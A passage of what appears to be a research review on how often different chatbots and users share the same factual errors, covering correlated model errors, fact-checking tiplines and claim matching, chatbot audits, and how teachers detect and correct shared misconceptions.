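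The measured excess agreement also depends on which models are included. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably have much in common. The excess among OpenAI's models showed up as the researchers added models from other companies.

Suppose every model in a study gets the same 20 questions wrong. Those questions will look very hard, and their difficulty will seem to explain the shared errors. If the study also included equally able models that got them right, the questions would no longer look so hard, and the first group's shared errors would need another explanation. A study that includes only similar models can therefore fail to detect a monoculture among them.

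Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the HELM models really err independently or are too alike for the analysis to detect their dependence. The Hugging Face models, however, fell into two clusters, which seemed to follow developer and model family more closely than strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists among them.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also adjusts for tempting options by comparing each pair of models with the other models' answers to the same question, instead of with random choice.

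For a teacher or fact-checker estimating how many people might hold the same wrong answer, the unadjusted figures are still the relevant ones. If two chatbots give the same false date, their users share an error whether the cause is a hard question or similar training. The cause matters more when someone is choosing how to check an answer. If the question is simply hard, an equally capable model from another company is likely to fail too, so the best checker is a more capable model or a specialist. If the models learned the same mistake from the same text, a model trained on different data could catch it even if it is no more capable.

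### Multiple-choice tests and free text

Wrong answers match more often in a multiple-choice test because the model must choose from a short list. A chatbot asked for the year of a battle has no such list and could give any of hundreds of wrong years. The 42% and 60% figures therefore don't apply directly to ordinary conversations.

Writers of multiple-choice tests choose wrong options that will tempt people who half know the subject. This concentrates wrong answers on a few common mistakes and may rule out others altogether. A model that would otherwise have invented an unusual answer has to pick one of the listed options, and another model may pick the same one.

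On multiple-choice questions, a preference for certain answer letters can make models' errors look related. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for particular letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content of the answer. Most of it came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and only a weaker pattern remained without that model.

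Models can choose different wrong answers even when a question has only a few options. In one example from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, three models each answered a difficult science question five times, which gives 125 ways to combine one answer from each model. All three answers were wrong in 60 of these combinations, but they were identical in only six of those 60.

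Models give matching wrong answers less often in free text, but it still happens. Tan and colleagues found that when one model consistently made an error, a second model consistently repeated it 9.6% of the time. In the study of invented skills, where models could make up any name, 1,728 combinations of a model and a prompt produced at least one confirmed invention. Among the most frequent invented names, *Skills That Don't Exist* found 219 that at least two models had produced. Users of different chatbots can therefore receive the same invented name, though this happens less reliably than with repeated requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

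When models estimate numbers, they also tend to err in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that errors from two different models had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.60 on three sets of rough-estimate questions and 0.37 on the fourth. Removing questions with suspect answer keys, which could have produced some of this correlation, made little difference. On two of the sets, combining 15 models reduced their systematic error by a factor of at most 1.04, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87.

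Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. These ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so a model that differs from the human rating isn't always wrong. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a higher average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors.

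Researchers can't convert a correlation between numerical errors into the percentage of users who receive the same false statement. They also have no agreed way to decide how often free-text answers should match by chance. Jo and colleagues say that their theory extends to free-text answers, but that a suitable baseline remains unclear. To set one, researchers would have to estimate how many wrong answers are plausible and how likely each one is, and the result would differ between a question about a catalogue number and one about the capital of Australia.

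### Users who are logged in

In most of the studies in this section, researchers asked questions without logging in or through an API, which lets other programs use the model and normally gives it no memory of the user. Many people use chatbots through an account with a memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT's memory grows mostly without users' instructions. Two people who type the same question may therefore be sending the model quite different information.

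In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) come closest to measuring what such people receive. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied back the responses. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API.

On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, real users got more varied responses than the API version gave. When asked for companies the user might like, the API version named Tesla 93% of the time, while real users saw it 35% of the time. If the responses were independent, two API users would both see Tesla in about 86% of cases and two real users in about 12%.

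But recommendations are supposed to vary with the person, and only two of the prompts were factual questions from a standard test of knowledge. The answers real users got to these were also more spread out, and on one question they included all four options. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen questions on which the models' answers already varied, so that the answers wouldn't all be obviously correct. These two questions therefore can't show how often personalization would lead a model to give different answers where it normally repeats the same error to everyone.

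The greater variety may have causes besides personalization. Encarnación and colleagues found that a chatbot's website can give different answers from the API even to users who aren't logged in. Some participants also ignored the instruction to start a new conversation for every question. Wang and colleagues found earlier messages in four of the 32 conversations they examined. Half the people who began the survey didn't finish it, partly because they were reluctant to create or log in to an account.

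The researchers used simulated users to test more factual questions. They asked GPT-4o mini 514 questions after each of ten different conversation histories. On 23% of the questions, at least one of the ten answers was an option that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 25%. Some new answers would appear by chance in any second set of ten runs, so the figures overstate the effect of the histories. They also don't show whether the new answers were wrong or whether several simulated users received the same one.

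No study covered here measures how errors correlate across real, logged-in users. Researchers would need to ask the model the same factual questions through many people's own accounts, without selecting questions it is known to answer inconsistently. They would also need to record each wrong answer exactly and, for comparison, repeat the questions without any user's history. They could then count how often two people get the same wrong answer and see whether personalization scatters errors or leaves most of them shared.

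Such a study is possible because people can donate their chatbot records to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used donated records to study ChatGPT's memory. Wang and colleagues also ask AI companies to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble them, and to explain how their systems use the information.

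## What fact-checkers and auditors can see

Researchers who measure shared errors choose their own questions, but fact-checkers usually start from claims that people are already repeating, and they have time to check only some of them. Before they correct a chatbot's error, they have to come across it and decide it deserves an article. Both are more likely when many people share the error.

### How fact-checkers choose claims

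*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British charity Full Fact decides what to check. Full Fact favours claims that bear on a current public debate, could harm people, have spread widely or would make a useful case study. It also considers posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. Dangerous advice that a chatbot gave to one person would meet the harm criterion but few of the others.

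News editors interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) also considered how many people a claim was likely to mislead. European fact-checkers in *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022) treated popularity as only one factor, though most wanted earlier warnings that a claim was about to go viral. Few of the fact-checkers interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) had a systematic way of ranking claims by the harm they could do.

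Repetition matters partly because it shows that a claim is spreading, and partly because one article can then serve many readers. Fact-checkers also often avoid "fringe" claims because an article could bring those claims more attention, according to *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021). If a chatbot told one person something false, an article about it would introduce the falsehood to everyone else who read it.

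Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn that published fact-checks are not a random sample of claims, because fact-checkers choose what to investigate and often drop inconclusive cases. We therefore can't use fact-checkers' archives to estimate how common scattered errors are.

### What people send to tiplines

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them, unless a recipient reports one. To find false claims in these conversations, fact-checkers run tiplines, which are WhatsApp numbers that people can forward suspicious messages to. If the fact-checkers have already written about the claim, the person who forwarded the message gets the article immediately.

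Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, studied a tipline that received 157,995 messages in four months around India's 2019 general election. To judge how much the tipline had caught, they compared these messages with posts from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about politics. They also used images from the Indian social network ShareChat and fact-checks published during the same period.

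The tipline received 67% of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, and 23% of the equally popular text messages. Published fact-checks matched only 10% of those texts (12 out of 119). Among the most-shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, compared with about half of all images found in both places.

Many people sent the tipline the same claims. The researchers used software to group text messages by meaning, and a journalist examined the 559 groups that contained at least five different versions of a message. Of these, 257 contained a claim that could be checked. Those 257 groups held 9,604 submissions, or about 37 per claim, and 7,068 of the submissions were exact copies of others. The most common election claim was false advice about what to do if your name is missing from the voter list, which people sent 2,121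 times in five languages.

But the software had sorted the texts into 20,856 clusters, so the journalist examined fewer than 3% of them. A false claim that only one person received would be among the rest. The tipline received some rare material, since three-quarters of its image clusters matched nothing in the public groups. Many of those images may have been circulating in private groups, however. A tipline can therefore receive a scattered error, but fact-checkers who start with the largest clusters will probably never read it.

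### How long an answer takes

Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, examined tiplines run by members of a consortium of Indian fact-checkers. They analyzed 580 claims from 451 users, written in English, Hindi or Telugu. On average, the fact-checkers published a response 2.92 days after someone first submitted a claim, and they dealt with about 94% of the claims within four days.

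Fact-checkers gave no verdict of true or false on about two-thirds of the claims, usually because the claims were outside their remit or gave too little information. One user wrote only "about hospital's negligence", in a mixture of Hindi and English. The study included only messages that fact-checkers had given some rating, so it can't show how many others they left unanswered.

A three-day delay matters less when many people ask about the same claim, because those who ask after the fact-checkers' article appears can receive it at once. If only one person has received the error, that person has to wait. In the 2019 data, half of the submissions about a claim arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. If fact-checkers then had taken as long as those in 2021, between a tenth and a half of the people who asked would have done so after the article appeared.

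Shahi and Hale also found that no user in their data had sent claims to more than one organisation. This could make even a shared error harder to notice. If three people report the same false claim to three different tiplines, each organisation sees one report and doesn't know about the other two.

### How claim matching works

Fact-checkers can recognise a few matching messages by reading them, but a large tipline needs software. The 2021 paper by Kazemi and colleagues defines claim matching as identifying messages that one fact-check can answer. A typical system works as follows:

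1. A language model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a new message arrives, the system compares its embedding with those of earlier messages and published fact-checks. A common measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b are the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
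3. If the closest earlier message scores above a threshold, the new message joins its group. Otherwise it starts a new group. The study of the 2019 tipline used a threshold of 0.9.
4. Fact-checkers use the size of each group to judge how many people have encountered the claim.
5. Once they have written an article, the system can send it to everyone who asked and to anyone who submits a matching message later.

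Two messages can match despite different wording if one article could answer both. The 2021 paper gives the example of two warnings that barbers' napkins spread the coronavirus, both citing the same supposed US health official. But two almost identically worded warnings need separate articles if one is about a fake picture of Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and the other is about a fake picture of the cricketer Virat Kohli.

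Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested how well systems match a claim to an existing fact-check after people edit the claim. They compared 12 search methods, each followed by a slower program that ranked the 50 best candidates. When a language model reworded the claims, the results hardly changed and sometimes improved. Replacing every name in a claim, such as changing a "Harvard study" to an "Oxford study", worsened the results more. It lowered the scores of all 12 systems by 4 to 19 points out of 100 when they searched for full articles, even though the original fact-check still applied. The losses were mostly small when they searched short summaries.

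Software can probably match reports from two chatbot users who receive the same false claim in different words. It is more likely to fail when the chatbot invents different names or details for each user.

One article can still sometimes correct several scattered errors. If an AI tells one user that the Bob Marley museum opened in 1985 and another that it opened in 1987, an article that gives the correct year corrects both. In the example of 1,000 users and 100 questions, 100 such articles would cover all 10,000 scattered errors. But fact-checkers would seldom know which articles to write. Even if they grouped reports by question, only 100 people would be wrong about each one, and in the earlier model of matching reports, each question would then have a 1.4% chance of being corrected.

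Invented catalogue numbers are harder to correct because readers ask about different documents. An article that exposes one false number doesn't help a reader who received another, and if the document doesn't exist, there is no correct number to publish.

### Forwarded messages are copies

A forwarded message usually keeps its wording, which is why nearly three-quarters of the checkable submissions in 2019 were exact copies. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user. Matching software can handle the differences in wording, but other differences between forwarded messages and chatbot answers are harder to overcome.

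When someone forwards a false health claim to a family group, the group may include a nurse who can report it, as the financial adviser could with a printed advert. Only the person who asked a chatbot sees its answer unless they pass it on, so a tipline for chatbot answers would otherwise depend on that person doubting what they read.

Fact-checkers can judge many forwarded messages from the text alone, but to work out why a chatbot gave an answer, they may need the user's question, the earlier conversation and whatever the chatbot remembered about the user. Kazemi and colleagues could estimate what the 2019 tipline had missed by comparing it with messages from public groups. The operators of a chatbot tipline could not do the same, because there are no public groups of chatbot answers.

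### Full Fact's test of chatbots

Fact-checkers can question chatbots directly instead of waiting for reports. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims just before it published articles on them. For each claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models through their APIs. They asked again after the article came out.

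The charity recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, of which 33 came before publication and six after. Each of the 33 entries covers one claim but can include several models. They divide as follows:

| Models that were wrong before publication | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16 |
| Two or more, all making the same error | 12 |
| Two or more, each making a different error | 4 |
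| Three, of which two made a similar error | 1 |

In 11 of the 12 entries where the errors matched, the models came from at least two companies. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real. The 33 entries contain 60 wrong answers, and just over half matched another model's.

The format of the questions explains some of this agreement. Seven of the 12 matching errors were about whether a fake image or video was real, which leaves only one possible wrong answer. In the other five, models agreed on a false description. For example, three models said a video of a gas explosion in Russia showed a fire in Belfast. They may have taken the description from the question or a linked post, since OpenAI says that some prompts contained links to social media posts.

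Other errors were scattered across models. Grok described a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia as showing people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. An article that correctly identifies the picture refutes both descriptions, but someone who believed the Burning Man version might have no reason to look for an article about Crimea.

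Some answers improved after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly, and Grok and one Gemini model cited the charity's articles when they corrected two other errors. In five cases, at least one model still gave the wrong answer. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, but only Grok is listed as wrong after publication. An article may therefore turn an error shared by several chatbots into one that only a single chatbot's users see. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said wrongly that he was not the mayor.

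The test had no comparison group of claims without a Full Fact article, so some answers might have improved anyway as other outlets reported the facts. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that the API doesn't give the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them.

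This method is good at finding false claims that are already circulating and that chatbots accept, but it finds a chatbot's own inventions only by luck. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports, but then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. The reporters found that error only because they had asked about a different false claim.

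In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used a similar method and got more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries after NPR shared them with the company. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, but objected that people rarely ask such questions. If companies change their answers to the questions in a published test, anyone who repeats the test will overestimate the quality of the answers to other questions.

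### Asking the same question again

An auditor can't tell from a single answer whether an error is shared. In the audit mentioned earlier, *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), the accuracy of repeated answers differed for up to 53% of prompts. In October 2023, four people typed the same 28 questions about the war in Ukraine into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat. They opened a new chat for each question and worked at about the same time on the same university network, so most of the variation probably came from randomness. The chatbots have changed a lot since then, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

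The 53% figure came from two sets of answers from Bing Chat. One set of answers from Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, while another called it a realistic possibility. At the other extreme, two sets of answers from Perplexity differed in accuracy on only 3% of the questions. Overall, 36% of Perplexity's answers did not fully match the experts', so those two sets very probably fell short on mostly the same questions.

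A later audit, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found less variation. On one day in April 2025, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin claims. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the verdict changed in 3–4% of cases for three of the chatbots and in 17% for Gemini.

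We can use these figures to estimate how often two Gemini users would have received the same error. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its responses. Two wrong verdicts on the same claim can't differ, so y is zero in the formula from the previous section, and the rate at which both users are wrong is:

W = e − D/2 = 13.5% − 17%/2 = 5%

If one user received an error, a second user with the same prompt would have received it 37% of the time (5/13.5). This estimate is based on about 14 wrong responses. The other chatbots had a low rate of variation mostly because they were seldom wrong, so the low rate isn't evidence that their users shared errors.

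Several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same prompts. Alyukov and colleagues suspect that the cause is data voids, topics with little reliable coverage online. A chatbot that searches the web about one may find only the false story, and other chatbots may find the same one. In this audit, chatbots referred to a network of pro-Kremlin websites almost only in response to prompts about obscure details. Famous falsehoods are easier for chatbots to reject because many outlets have debunked them. Fact-checkers therefore have a reason to write about some obscure claims, although their usual criteria discourage it.

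The error rate also depends heavily on which questions are asked. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from the same network in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticise that report for using obscure prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters. They used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five others about very specific claims and three about widely debunked ones.

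Repeating a question helps auditors find errors that come from randomness, but rare errors require many repetitions. If a share p of users would receive a particular wrong answer, an auditor who asks n times will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of users who would receive the wrong answer | Asked once | Asked 4 times | Asked 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
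| 50% | 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% |

Auditors can still measure how common scattered errors are without finding every one. If a model gives the right catalogue number 30% of the time, an auditor who asks for it 100 times will see about 70 false numbers. That error rate is enough to justify a general warning like the Red Cross archive's.

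### The settings that auditors can't copy

The table assumes that the auditor's questions reach the chatbot the same way as everyone else's. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tested this assumption for health advice. They put 50 patient questions from an online medical service to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. They asked each model every question three times through ChatGPT and three times through OpenAI's API, which produced 600 responses.

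The researchers compared responses using Jaccard overlap, the number of items that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. If two responses each cite six web pages and have one in common, the overlap is 1/11, or about 9%. They measured the overlap between repeated responses from the same service and between responses from ChatGPT and the API.

| What the researchers compared | Same service | ChatGPT and API |
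|---|---|---|
| Web pages cited (GPT-5.4) | 17–18% | 10.9% |
| Websites cited (GPT-5.4) | 39% | 29.8% |
| Clinical content, GPT-5.3 | 65% | 62% |
| Clinical content, GPT-5.4 | 62% | 59% |

Clinical content means the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that a response added to those in the patient's question. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same health question will therefore see mostly different sources but much the same medical suggestions. If a suggestion is wrong, many users could share the error even though they have different links to check. Pu and colleagues didn't assess whether the suggestions were correct, so their results don't show how often users share an error.

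Auditors can't simply adjust API results to match ChatGPT, because the differences between the two change with the model. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of responses, compared with 54% for the API. With GPT-5.4, the difference was reversed, with 52% for ChatGPT and 77% for the API.

These differences appeared even though the researchers had excluded memory, earlier conversations, medical records and personal settings. Ordinary users may have all of these, and OpenAI doesn't publish all the instructions that ChatGPT receives along with a question. The API also has no equivalent of some features, such as ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records. When the researchers tested ChatGPT Health, it activated for only 42 of the 50 questions, because the other eight were about someone else's health. The available models also change. By August 2026,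 ChatGPT still offered only one of the two models that the researchers had tested in April.

Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which a user alleges that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to the user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. An auditor who submitted the same symptoms through the API might receive sound advice, but other users of the same religion could still be at risk.

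The researchers want regulators to require an API from every company that offers health AI to the public. The API would reproduce the consumer product, so that independent researchers could test it on a large scale. They argue that without this access, only the companies will be able to assess what patients receive. Auditors could use the API to ask the same question as thousands of invented users with different histories, then count how many received the same wrong answer. This would reveal errors that affect a whole group, such as users who mention a particular religion.

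Auditors can't reproduce the answer a particular person received without that person's history, and even with it, randomness might change the result. With a saved copy of the conversation, they could correct the answer for that person, but they wouldn't know whether anyone else had received it.

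## How teachers find and correct wrong beliefs

Teachers see the same pupils every week, read their work and can test what they believe, whereas auditors seldom meet the people a chatbot has misled. Teachers also dealt with shared errors long before chatbots existed, because pupils arrive with many of the same wrong ideas. A teacher can learn these misconceptions, write questions that reveal them and prepare a lesson against them, which is much harder to do for a mistake that only one pupil will make.

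### A test made of known mistakes

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options represent beliefs that researchers have found among students. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents one on Newton's account of force and motion, and lists 28 misconceptions with the options that suggest each. In the test's second question, students compare the forces that a truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide.

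| Option | Belief it suggests |
|---|---|
| A. The truck exerts the greater force | Greater mass means greater force |
| B. The car exerts the greater force | None listed |
| C. Neither exerts a force, and the car is simply in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
| D. Only the truck exerts a force | Greater mass means greater force |
| E. The two forces are equal | Correct (Newton's third law) |

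A teacher who counts how many students chose each answer learns which belief to correct as well as how many students are wrong. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their choices, their explanations were predictable and very similar to those from earlier interviews. Hestenes and colleagues therefore tell teachers they needn't interview every new class, because the same misconceptions will be there.

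### Teachers who know the common wrong answer

Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, describe a 2013 study they published with three colleagues on whether it helps for teachers to know their students' misconceptions. They gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 American middle-school science teachers and their 9,556 students. The teachers also predicted which wrong answer students would choose most often. The students took the test at the beginning, middle and end of the school year.

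Twelve of the twenty questions had a strong misconception, meaning that at least half of the students who got the question wrong chose the same wrong answer. One of these asked what had happened to the wax of a burnt-out candle. 17% of students knew that it had turned into invisible gases, while 59% thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. On the other eight questions, the wrong answers were more scattered.

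The teachers answered more than 80% of both sets of questions correctly, but on average they could identify the most common wrong answer to only five of the 12 misconception questions. The next table shows how much their students improved over the year, measured in standard deviations of their scores on the first test.

| What the teacher knew | Questions without a strong misconception | Questions with one |
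|---|---|---|
| Not the correct answer | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| The correct answer only | 0.77 (whether or not they could predict the wrong one) | 0.40 |
| The correct answer and the common wrong one | | 0.56 |

On questions where students' mistakes were scattered, a teacher only needed to know the correct answer for students to improve. On questions where students shared a misconception, knowing the correct answer made almost no difference unless the teacher also knew the misconception. Even then, students improved less than they did on the other questions with a teacher who knew the answer.

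The 27% of students who got fewer than half of four simple reading and maths questions right made no significant progress on the misconception questions, whatever their teacher knew. A knowledgeable teacher did help them on the other questions. They may have misread the misconception questions or not tried very hard.

These results are the closest thing to a classroom comparison of shared and scattered errors, and they support the view that shared errors are harder to correct. But the teachers were volunteers and their knowledge was not randomly assigned, so those who could predict wrong answers may have been better teachers in other ways. Scattered answers on a test may also be guesses, and a student who guesses has no belief to give up, unlike one who has read a confident false answer from a chatbot.

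In the study, teachers also got 17.5% of the misconception questions wrong, usually by choosing the same wrong answer as their students. They therefore shared the students' mistake on roughly 9% to 16% of these questions, and would presumably have marked it correct.

### Easy to anticipate and hard to change

A teacher can know which misconception to expect and still fail to correct it. Hestenes and colleagues report that 612 students in ordinary Arizona high-school physics courses averaged 27% on the inventory before the course and 48% after it. They write that simply telling students about their misconceptions has very little effect. Some misconceptions last for years. When Hestenes interviewed 16 new graduate students in physics, three still didn't understand Newton's third law, which the truck question tests.

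Much larger improvements are possible. The three graduate students corrected their mistakes when Hestenes led them through the problem with questions, and Swackhamer's honours students went from 28% to 66% with a method based on laboratory work and class discussion. The Arizona teachers spent six weeks learning the same method, but their students' results hardly changed. Hestenes and colleagues think the teachers were too busy with the computers and activities to absorb the ideas behind them.

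A correction prepared in advance may also work less well than a conversation. In a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), some pupils who chose a wrong answer received a hint written in advance for that mistake. A live chat with a human tutor was far more effective at helping pupils correct the mistake immediately. But sending a prepared hint to another thousand pupils who make the same mistake takes almost no extra work.

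AI tutors could make individual correction easy too. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an AI tutor that asked guiding questions led learners to the right answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On later questions about the same material, these learners scored 9 percentage points higher than learners who received only explanations. A tutor like this doesn't need a list of expected mistakes, so it could help with scattered errors. But if a learner picked up the mistake from a chatbot that runs on the same model, the tutor might repeat it.

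The planning advantage also depends on the error staying the same. Students' ideas about trucks and cars have changed little, but a company can replace its model during the school year. A lesson that corrects a chatbot's common mistake may be out of date by the time the teacher gives it, unless the mistake is a misconception the chatbot inherited from people, which pupils will bring to class anyway.

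### Learners who used a faulty chatbot

Most learners miss a chatbot's mistakes when checking is left to them. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, and were offered a small payment for using the button. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants whose chatbot made errors averaged 25% to 30% on the affected practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

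Learners who knew less about statistics lost more marks. Many participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help someone who knows little or already believes the mistake.

Students who rate an AI's feedback may not notice its errors. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated incorrect feedback an average of 4.0 out of 5 for correctness and correct feedback 4.3. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only nine cases of incorrect feedback.

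Telling students to evaluate an AI's work doesn't ensure that they do it. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) randomly assigned Chinese undergraduates to different ways of sharing report writing with an AI. Students who tended to depend on AI were more likely to hand evaluation back to it. Afterwards, 639 students looked for 12 errors planted in an AI-written report, including invented references and faulty reasoning. Students' satisfaction with their work was almost unrelated to how many errors they caught.

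Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested errors that many users would share. They asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory 100 times. The model always answered 11 correctly and never answered three correctly. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option every time. They then showed 38 engineering students two correct solutions and two wrong ones, both of a kind that the model gave repeatedly. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time, but they also rejected 21% of the correct ones. A shared error can therefore be easy to catch for people who have studied the subject and are judging one answer at a time.

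Some learners improve with an unreliable AI. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback or maths feedback that was entirely right, half wrong or entirely wrong. Those whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, so they probably noticed the errors and worked the problems out themselves. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

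In *From Intuition to Understanding*, Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025) told physics students that their AI "peer" could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Students who discussed their own mistakes with it later scored 73.2% on the Force Concept Inventory, compared with 62.7% for students who discussed the history of physics with it. They found early evidence that the improvement didn't depend on whether the AI was right. But a chatbot that is right nine times in ten gives learners less reason for caution than one that is always wrong or comes with a specific warning.

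General warnings about AI mistakes change learners' behaviour, but perhaps not in the way a teacher would want. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) told some of 252 Japanese seventh-graders that their maths tutor could make mistakes. These pupils asked for more hints but made about as many errors as the others. The tutor never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch one. In a later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues found that fewer learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. Shorter answers helped learners catch faulty logic.

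Even a 15% reporting rate could be enough to expose a shared error in a class. If 30 pupils all receive the same wrong answer and each independently has a 15% chance of telling the teacher, the teacher has a 99% chance (1 − 0.85³⁰) of hearing about it. If each pupil receives a different wrong answer, the teacher hears about four or five of the 30 on average. The reporting rate would probably be lower without the button and the payment. At 1%, the chance of hearing about the shared error falls to 26%.

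### Whether teachers notice AI errors in pupils' work

Teachers can find errors while marking, without waiting for someone to report them, but there is little evidence on how often they do. Fan and Chang planted invented references partly because supervisors encounter these more often than any other AI failure. Anyone who looks up an invented reference can easily confirm that it is false, so such references may be overrepresented among the errors that supervisors know about.

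Reading many pieces of work together can show where errors are most common. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on a mock statistics exam. Each student saw only their own feedback, but reviewers who read every student's feedback found errors in 25 of the 38 tasks, with more errors in some tasks than in others. The study warns that misleading explanations of statistical concepts could do "silent" harm because students wouldn't notice them. However, the reviewers were looking for errors in AI feedback, which is a different task from marking students' essays.

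A teacher who sees the same odd mistake in many essays might also suspect a common source. Hestenes and colleagues note that when all students in a class choose the same wrong answers, the test may have leaked or the teacher may have taught to it. This clue works best for unusual mistakes. Only 10% of students in the candle study thought the wax had turned into energy, about three in a class of 30. If 20 pupils wrote this after using a chatbot, the teacher would have good reason to ask where they had read it. If the chatbot had instead told them that all the wax dripped into the holder, the number who believed this might rise from 18 to 25, and the teacher could easily mistake the result for that of an ordinary class.

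### An experiment that would compare the two patterns

No published experiment appears to have compared shared with scattered AI errors in a classroom. Researchers could do so with 90 classes of 30 pupils, assigning whole classes at random because classmates talk to each other. Every pupil would ask a chatbot the same ten questions and use the answers in an essay.

The researchers would write six plausible wrong answers to each question, 60 in total. In 30 classes, all the pupils in a class would receive the same two wrong answers, and each class would receive a different two. In another 30, each pupil in a class would receive a different two of the 60. The last 30 would receive only correct answers. Each wrong answer would then reach 30 pupils in one class and 30 pupils spread across different classes, so differences in plausibility couldn't explain the result.

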